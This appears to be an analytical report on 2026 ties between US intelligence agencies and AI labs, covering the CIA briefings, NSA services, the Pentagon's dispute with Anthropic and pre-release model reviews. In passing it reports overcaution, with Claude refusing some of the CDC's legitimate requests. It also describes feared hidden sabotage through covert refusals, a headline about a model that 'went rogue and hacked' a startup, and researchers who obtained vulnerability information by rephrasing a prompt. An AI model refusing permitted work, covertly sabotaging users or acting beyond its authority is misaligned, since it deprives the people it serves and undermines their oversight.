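
### What the White House promised in April

In NSTM-4, a memorandum issued on April 23, 2026, the White House science office promised to tell US AI companies about foreign distillation campaigns, "including the tactics employed and actors involved". It also promised to help companies coordinate with each other and to develop best practices with them. The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* explains that the memorandum states a policy and, unlike a regulation, does not bind anyone. The White House did not answer a request for details of its work with industry, according to ASIS's *U.S. Government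 Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*.

The government has since kept part of its promise. NSTM-4 named no companies, but the joint advisory of September named six, described their methods and recommended defences. Distillers can read an advisory too, so agencies have to leave out anything that would reveal how they got their information. The promise to help labs coordinate has been harder to keep, as the continuing argument about antitrust shows.

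CNAS proposed a more private arrangement in June, in which the NSA would tell labs who was behind anonymous accounts, which networks the resellers used and where several campaigns seemed to be coordinated. The NSA already does similar work with defence contractors through its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, mostly without classified information. That would suit AI companies, since few had staff with security clearances or rooms approved for secret documents. For material too sensitive to declassify, CNAS suggested clearing a few investigators at each major company.

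### The CIA briefings

On December 8, 2026, The Washington Post reported that the CIA was giving leading American AI companies some top-secret intelligence and analysis about China's AI programmes. The table draws on two summaries of that report, TechSpot's *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026) and Stan's *China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs* (2026).

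| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| The CIA shares top-secret intelligence with US AI companies | One current and two former US officials |
| A new CIA unit runs the briefings | One former official |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's AI company receive them | One current and one former official |
| The CIA has told Congress | The current official |

According to the report, the briefings cover China's AI strategy, where Beijing is advancing or struggling, and which American technologies Chinese spies are after. They are meant to help US companies stay ahead of China.

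All the officials are anonymous, but three of them confirmed that the programme exists, and one still works for the government, so the basic claim is fairly credible. The Post could not confirm which companies take part or how detailed the material is, so TechSpot's headline overstates the evidence by naming three companies as recipients. The CIA declined to comment, and the companies either declined or did not reply. The Post disclosed that it has a content partnership with OpenAI.

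China's foreign ministry said the next day that it was "gravely concerned". Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, accused US intelligence agencies of treating competition as a security issue and stealing other countries' trade secrets, an accusation that American officials usually make against China.

### The rule against spying for companies

The CIA has long avoided stealing foreign companies' secrets to help particular American ones. Presidents and agency heads reasoned that spies exist to protect national security, and that giving stolen secrets to chosen companies would distort the American market. President Obama put the rule in writing in 2014. President Biden's 2022 order on electronic surveillance repeats that agencies may not collect foreign trade secrets "to afford a competitive advantage to United States companies", though they may do so to protect the national security of the United States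 or its allies. The CIA would not tell the Post how the briefings fit with this order.

A critic who says the briefings break the written rule would need to show that the CIA was using private companies' secrets, that somebody had collected those secrets through electronic surveillance, and that the purpose was to give American companies a competitive advantage.

The CIA might not need any company's secrets to describe China's strategy, because a government's plans are not trade secrets. The agency has also collected intelligence on other countries' technological progress for decades. But companies build most of China's leading models, so an account of where China is struggling is likely to draw on what is happening inside those companies, unless it is very general.

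How the CIA got the information matters legally, because the 2022 order concerns electronic surveillance and the CIA relies largely on human sources. If an engineer in Hangzhou sold the agency a document, the order might not apply. The reasons for the rule still would, since a stolen document distorts the market just as much whether the thief used a wiretap or a bribe.

The hardest question is the purpose of collection. The order restricts why agencies collect secrets more than what they do with them later. The CIA could gather intelligence on Chinese AI for the president, who needs it, and then give the labs a summary. The claim that the intelligence was collected for the president gets weaker as the briefings become routine. If a lab asks whether a certain training method worked in China and the CIA sends a source to find out, the agency is collecting for the lab.

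The officials' stated aim of keeping US companies ahead is also uncomfortably close to what the order forbids. There is a serious argument that a lead in AI is itself a matter of national security, because the same models can help with hacking and weapons, but one could say much the same about chips, batteries and aircraft engines. If keeping a strategically important industry ahead is enough to qualify, the exception covers most of the companies that a spy agency would want to help.

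### Warnings and progress reports

A briefing can tell a lab very different things. These examples are invented:

| What the CIA tells the lab | What the lab can do with it |
|---|---|
| "Chinese intelligence is trying to recruit your chip engineers" | Warn and protect them |
| "Beijing is planning three new computing centres" | Revise its forecasts |
| "A Shenzhen company's next model is six months late" | Delay its own launch, or spend longer on safety |
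| "The company's new training method failed at large scale" | Avoid spending money on the same method |

The warning about recruiters helps the lab keep what it already has. US intelligence and law-enforcement agencies regularly give companies such warnings about cyber threats, often hiding the source. These warnings may still give a company some advantage, because a list of what Chinese spies want also shows what China lacks. The current official told the Post that this was open to debate. But any advantage is small, and withholding the warning would leave the company exposed to a crime.

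News of the failed method gives the lab a research result that somebody else paid for. Under US law, knowledge of what does not work can be a trade secret. If a Chinese agency told DeepSeek which of OpenAI's experiments had failed, American officials would call it theft. The Post's phrase about where China is "advancing or struggling" could describe anything from the computing centres to the failed method, so the level of detail matters most, and the newspaper could not confirm it.

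There is a good argument for sharing some intelligence on rivals' progress with labs. Labs that overestimate their rivals may rush, while a lab that knows a Chinese competitor is six months behind has time for more safety testing. The government could give labs a general estimate of the gap without revealing any company's methods. Labs would still have to trust the estimate, and an agency that wanted them to go faster could select alarming evidence.

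During the Cold War, the CIA gave American defence contractors stolen plans for Soviet weapons to help them design better aircraft and missiles. This is a precedent for giving companies foreign secrets, but the contractors were building weapons for the US government, whereas AI labs mostly sell to the public and compete with Chinese companies for customers.

### Who gets briefed

Who receives the intelligence matters more for progress reports than for warnings. A small competitor loses nothing if the CIA warns Google about a spy in its offices. But if the agency tells only the five companies reported to receive its briefings that an expensive method has failed, a startup in Boston with far less money and computing power may spend its last $20 million finding out for itself. The briefings would also leave out companies in allied countries, such as Mistral in France, although TechSpot notes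 that France has reportedly spied on American companies.

The government could reduce this unfairness by briefing every US developer that meets published security requirements, or by publishing a declassified version of the briefing. But each extra recipient makes a leak more likely, and even the large labs are not very secure. OpenAI recently found a recorder in one of its meeting rooms. If a Chinese spy inside a lab learned what the CIA knew about a company in Shenzhen, people in Shenzhen could go to prison.

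Secrecy also makes the intelligence harder to use. A cleared executive who learns that a rival's method has failed may want to cancel a similar project, but she cannot tell her engineers why, and they might reasonably object. She could invent a reason, or let them continue and waste the money.

The written rule restricts agencies but doesn't cover what labs discover by themselves. Among the requests that DeepSeek forwarded to Claude, Anthropic found a Chinese technology company's full specifications and strategic objectives for its main AI programme. Anthropic got them without spying, because a competitor's supplier had carelessly sent them. If Anthropic passed such a document to the CIA, which then briefed OpenAI, OpenAI would learn a Chinese company's secrets from a US intelligence agency that had never set out to collect them. Nothing suggests that this has happened.

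## The NSA and other agencies as protector, customer and gatekeeper

The CIA briefings are one of several ties between US agencies and the labs. An agency can also help a lab defend itself, buy its models, or influence when it releases them. The NSA now does all three, though these roles conflict. A protector needs the lab to be frank about its weaknesses, a customer wants as few restrictions as possible, and a gatekeeper may have to stop a launch.

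### Protector

General Paul Nakasone, then director of the NSA, announced the agency's AI Security Center in September 2023. The centre is part of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. Its most visible work is published advice. In April 2024 it issued guidance with CISA, the FBI and agencies from four allied countries on how to deploy AI systems securely. That guidance was mainly for organisations that run models built by others. The NSA's September 2026 advisory on distillation was more directly useful to the labs.

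Besides advice, the NSA offers defence contractors free services, such as blocking connections to known malicious web addresses and scanning their networks from outside for weak points. Labs would like similar help, and two presidents have taken steps to provide it.

President Biden's memorandum of October 2024, whose long title appears in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, told the NSA to build up classified testing of how much models could help hackers. It also made the body now called CAISI the labs' main point of contact. President Trump replaced the memorandum on June 5, 2026. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until early October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. The partnerships may include:

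- threat intelligence and joint test attacks
- help with vetting staff
- security research that companies cannot do alone
- better protection for data centres
- technical support like that given to defence contractors

GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes the memorandum as an attempt to speed up the government's use of AI while protecting the models from foreign theft. The list of services is optional, so an agency could meet the deadline by offering much less. Trump also asked for a plan for high-security government computing facilities, which could give labs some practical experience with the isolation that SL5 requires.

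In defence legislation signed in December 2025, Congress directed the NSA to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states. The directive does not require the agency to defend a lab's network, or a lab to accept its help.

The FBI acted within days of hearing from the employers in the Ding and Alfozan cases. But finding a spy whom no company has noticed takes counterintelligence staff, and the bureau has too few of them, according to press reports that it disputes. Its speed in those two cases does not show whether it has enough staff, because both began with evidence that a company had collected.

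### Customer

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers, since March 2025. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and OpenAI, Google and xAI received agreements of the same size that summer. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed to supply Claude to all three branches of government.

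Anthropic can see very little of this work. It hands the model to the Pentagon or a contractor and cannot read the prompts or see the risk score that Claude Gov gives each one. The investigators who catch Russian and Chinese operators by reading their prompts therefore cannot check on American operators in the same way. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were also looser than those for ordinary customers. By January 2026 they allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations.

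The NSA's use of Anthropic's restricted Mythos model is known mainly from the press. In April 2026, news outlets reported that the agency had begun to deploy it. Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, relays a Financial Times report that the NSA was using Mythos to attack foreign networks and that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. If the Financial Times report is right, this was compatible with Anthropic's terms as they stood in January.

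Other agencies also wanted Mythos but did not know whether they were allowed to use it. As of June 10, the White House had still not given them clear guidance (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*). CISA got full access to an early version at about that time, also without clear guidance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*). A week later, DiMolfetta reported that parts of the NSA had lost access to the newer Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

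The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had declared Anthropic a security risk in March and was trying to drop it as a supplier. Some NSA hackers were apparently relying on the company at the same time.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff, and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic defended the surveillance restriction by arguing that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible.

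In a letter that became public in January 2024, Nakasone confirmed that the NSA buys records of Americans' internet traffic from commercial brokers without a warrant. The records show which machines communicated, but not the contents of the messages. Few analysts have time to go through such data for everyone in a city, but a model could do it and write a profile of each resident. If buying the data is legal, requiring surveillance to be "lawful" is therefore a weak limit.

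The Pentagon complained that a supplier should not have a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said that Anthropic had told officials in December to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. A commander cannot reasonably be expected to do that in the middle of an operation. But a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can choose another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch.

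Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, threatened the company instead. On February 24, 2026, he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. The threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is indispensable.

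Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. Taken literally, Hegseth's ban would have covered Amazon and Google, whose data centres Anthropic depends on. The formal designation of March 3 was narrower, barring Anthropic from supplying national-security systems. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

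The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Court | Federal trial court | Federal appeals court, three judges |
| Decision | August 27, 2026, for Anthropic on most claims | September 25, 2026, for the Pentagon, 2 to 1 |
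| Main finding | The government unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it | The Pentagon had reason to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude |

In California, Judge Rita Lin asked how Anthropic could sabotage the Pentagon. Undisputed evidence showed that the Pentagon's copy of Claude does not change after delivery, and that Anthropic cannot access it, change it or switch it off. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of a critic, and wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

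In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from doing national-security work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). He also wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk that the 2018 act covers (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

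The difference comes partly from the wording of the laws. Section 3252 is about sabotage by an "adversary", while the 2018 act covers manipulation by "any person", which more easily includes an American company. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the appeals court for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words point to a different kind of threat.

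The fear has some basis, because Anthropic builds the next Claude and could train it to refuse tasks that the Pentagon considers lawful. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial Claude refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this, and the agency does not seem to have suspected malice. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, which should reveal open refusals but perhaps not hidden ones.

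But any lab could hide something in a model. Anthropic stood out because it announced what it would not allow, and a company planning sabotage would have done better to sign the contract and keep quiet. The evidence Lin describes makes retaliation the more convincing explanation. Katsas's ruling depends more on how much judges should defer to the Pentagon, and that deference is considerable. When the same court refused in April to suspend the designation, it stressed that the country was in an active military conflict.

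Neither case is over. The government was expected to appeal Lin's decision, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports that Michael insisted Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", which was correct under the 2018 act. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, arguing that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

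Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The filings it lists include support for Anthropic from a group of retired senior officers and from employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity.

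Winning might not bring the business back. By mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. Trump had also made much of the Pentagon's position general policy through NSPM-11, which requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or alter a model they depend on without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) highlights this clause as one of the main points for government suppliers. The memorandum does not define such a pattern, so a lab cannot know how many refusals would lead agencies to end its contracts.

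### Gatekeeper

Three days before signing NSPM-11, Trump signed an executive order on reviewing powerful models before their release. Administration officials had disagreed about the order. The White House postponed a signing planned for May 21 over worries about American competitiveness, and cut the review period from a proposed 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

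The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out how the review should work.

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified test of how good a model is at hacking.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
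4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before giving the model to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government may together choose those partners, for example companies that run power grids or banks.

Steps 3 to 5 are voluntary, and Trump wrote that the section does not authorise any compulsory licence for new models. Some news reports missed this. Fatimah (2026), for example, writes in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that Trump had "ordered federal reviews". The head of an intelligence agency decides which models are covered, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects the reviews to build on work by CAISI, which already tests models before release under voluntary agreements with major developers.

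The NSA is well suited to this role because it employs some of the best hackers in the world and can compare a model with secret methods that a civilian tester would never see. It also has a conflict of interest, because it breaks into foreign networks and can use unknown software flaws to do so only until somebody repairs them. During the 30 days, the NSA could use a model to collect flaws for its own operations before anyone else had the tool to find them. The order envisages limits on how the government uses a model it receives for review, and it creates a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. Labs could also insist on a written rule requiring the government to report any flaw it finds during a review.

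The government also has compulsory powers. The Commerce Department used one on June 12, when it imposed the ban on foreign users that led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, reports that a test by Amazon researchers triggered the ban. The researchers found that Fable would give information about software vulnerabilities if they rephrased a question, and Amazon took the finding to the White House.

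Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said that competing models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same ones without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability a normal feature of any model that writes secure code. One of them, Chris Wysopal, complained that "there's nothing open and public about how we are determining this". Amazon's motives were unclear, because it had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic but also sells competing models.

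OpenAI had a milder experience. It launched GPT-5.6 in July after delaying it at the government's request over national-security fears, according to Fatimah. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and few companies would want to risk refusing after that, so the review may be close to compulsory in practice even though it is formally voluntary.

An early review could still be better for labs than the June order was. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 three days after releasing it, when customers had already started to build on it. If the NSA had tested the model in May, the two sides could have argued about the flaw before anyone depended on the product. The 30-day limit also gives a developer a date to plan around.

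### Former officials at the labs

Nakasone, who announced the AI Security Center, left the NSA in February 2024. That June he joined the board of OpenAI, one of the companies the center is supposed to protect. Anthropic set up a national security advisory council in 2025. Its members include David Cohen, twice a deputy director of the CIA, and the former senator Roy Blunt, according to Constantin. Nakasone's position is more powerful than theirs because a board can dismiss the chief executive.

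The case for such appointments rests mostly on experience. Someone who has run operations against well-defended targets knows how a foreign service would approach a lab and can tell when a security team is overconfident, skills that are hard to learn any other way. A former director also knows whom to call when a lab finds something strange on its network.

The best-known objection came from Edward Snowden, the former contractor who revealed the NSA's mass surveillance in 2013. He called Nakasone's appointment a "willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on Earth". There is no public evidence that Nakasone or Cohen has given any agency access to users' conversations, and a director who did so secretly would breach his duty to the company. A more realistic worry is that someone who spent decades asking companies for data may find such requests reasonable when his own company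 receives them. Serving officials may also be reluctant to anger a lab that might hire them later.

Anthropic's experience suggests that these people's influence has limits. The company refused the Pentagon's terms while Cohen and Blunt were on its council, and their presence did not prevent the designation.

### The argument for closer ties

The argument has three premises: foreign states are attacking the labs, the labs cannot stop the strongest of these states on their own, and the agencies know things the labs do not.

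The first premise is plausible, but few public cases show that a government ordered the theft. A lab can still reasonably prepare for it, because the most skilled intruders are the least likely to be noticed.

The second premise has better support, since RAND and Anthropic both doubt that labs alone can stop the most capable states. But the agencies have had severe breaches themselves, so their help would lower the risk without removing it.

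The third premise is true of foreign hackers' methods and who gives them orders, but the labs know more about other matters. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic could describe how Chinese developers were copying Claude, seven months before the agencies published their advisory. An agency's knowledge is also useful to a lab only if the agency is willing to share it.

If all three premises are true, labs should accept warnings, vetting help and test attacks from the government. But the premises don't justify a lab selling its models to the same agencies, or the NSA helping decide which models need review. Those arrangements need separate justifications, such as the military value of AI or the danger of releasing a good hacking tool.

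A lab may find it hard to accept the agencies in one role and refuse them in the others. Agencies that cut off a company under NSPM-11 may grant exceptions of up to a year, and Trump listed "threat intelligence sharing" among the possible reasons for an exception. A lab that loses its contracts over a disagreement about surveillance might therefore need an exception to keep some of its protection against spies.

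#### Surveillance of users

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and political opinions, which makes a lab's records attractive to any intelligence service. A lab can share a suspected Chinese spy's payment card details without handing over everyone else's conversations. But a lab that sends account details every week may start to include conversations, and an agency that finds them useful will ask for more. NSPM-11 forbids unlawful surveillance, but the privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memorandum only "pays lip service" to the rights this protects.

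Labs could lower the risk by publishing how many accounts they report to agencies without a legal demand, and how many of those reports include conversations. An outside auditor could check the numbers without seeing any names.

#### Leverage over a company that refuses

The Pentagon dispute is the clearest evidence of this. Lin found that the government had punished a company for its views, using a law Congress wrote with foreign saboteurs in mind. A lab that also relied on the government for background checks and warnings about spies would have had more to lose.

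But the agencies can also depend on a lab. While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other officials were talking to Anthropic about Mythos, and the NSA was reportedly using it. Anthropic had something the agencies wanted and could not easily get elsewhere. A lab with an ordinary model and one large government contract would be in a much weaker position. If it gave in quietly, the dispute would probably never reach a court.

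#### Loss of trust abroad

A hospital in Germany or a bank in Brazil has to consider whether a US agency could read its prompts and, since June 2026, whether the US government could suddenly cut off its access. The order on Fable and Mythos applied to foreigners, including those in allied countries. David Linthicum, a technology analyst quoted by Roytburg, thought foreign customers might move towards models from their own countries, but said Europe has no real alternative yet.

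The damage from Snowden's disclosures about the NSA lasted for years. The European Union's highest court struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance, and companies on both sides of the Atlantic had to rewrite their contracts. Closer ties between labs and the NSA would give critics new material for similar lawsuits, even if the ties involved only protection against spies.

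### Britain

Britain divides the roles more clearly. Its AI Security Institute is part of the science ministry and tests frontier models before and after release under voluntary arrangements. Companies get advice on hackers from the National Cyber Security Centre, a branch of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ. They get advice on spies and insiders from a branch of MI5, the domestic security service. A lab can therefore submit a model for testing without dealing mainly with a spy agency, much as American labs could when CAISI was their main contact.

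The separation is incomplete, since the head of GCHQ sat on the advisory board of the institute's predecessor. Britain also has less power over the companies. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American group, and most of the other models the institute tests come from California. Constantin (2026) argues in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that a fight like the one with the Pentagon could not happen in the same way in Europe. If the institute thinks a model is dangerous, it can warn the developer and advise ministers, but it cannot take the model off the market.
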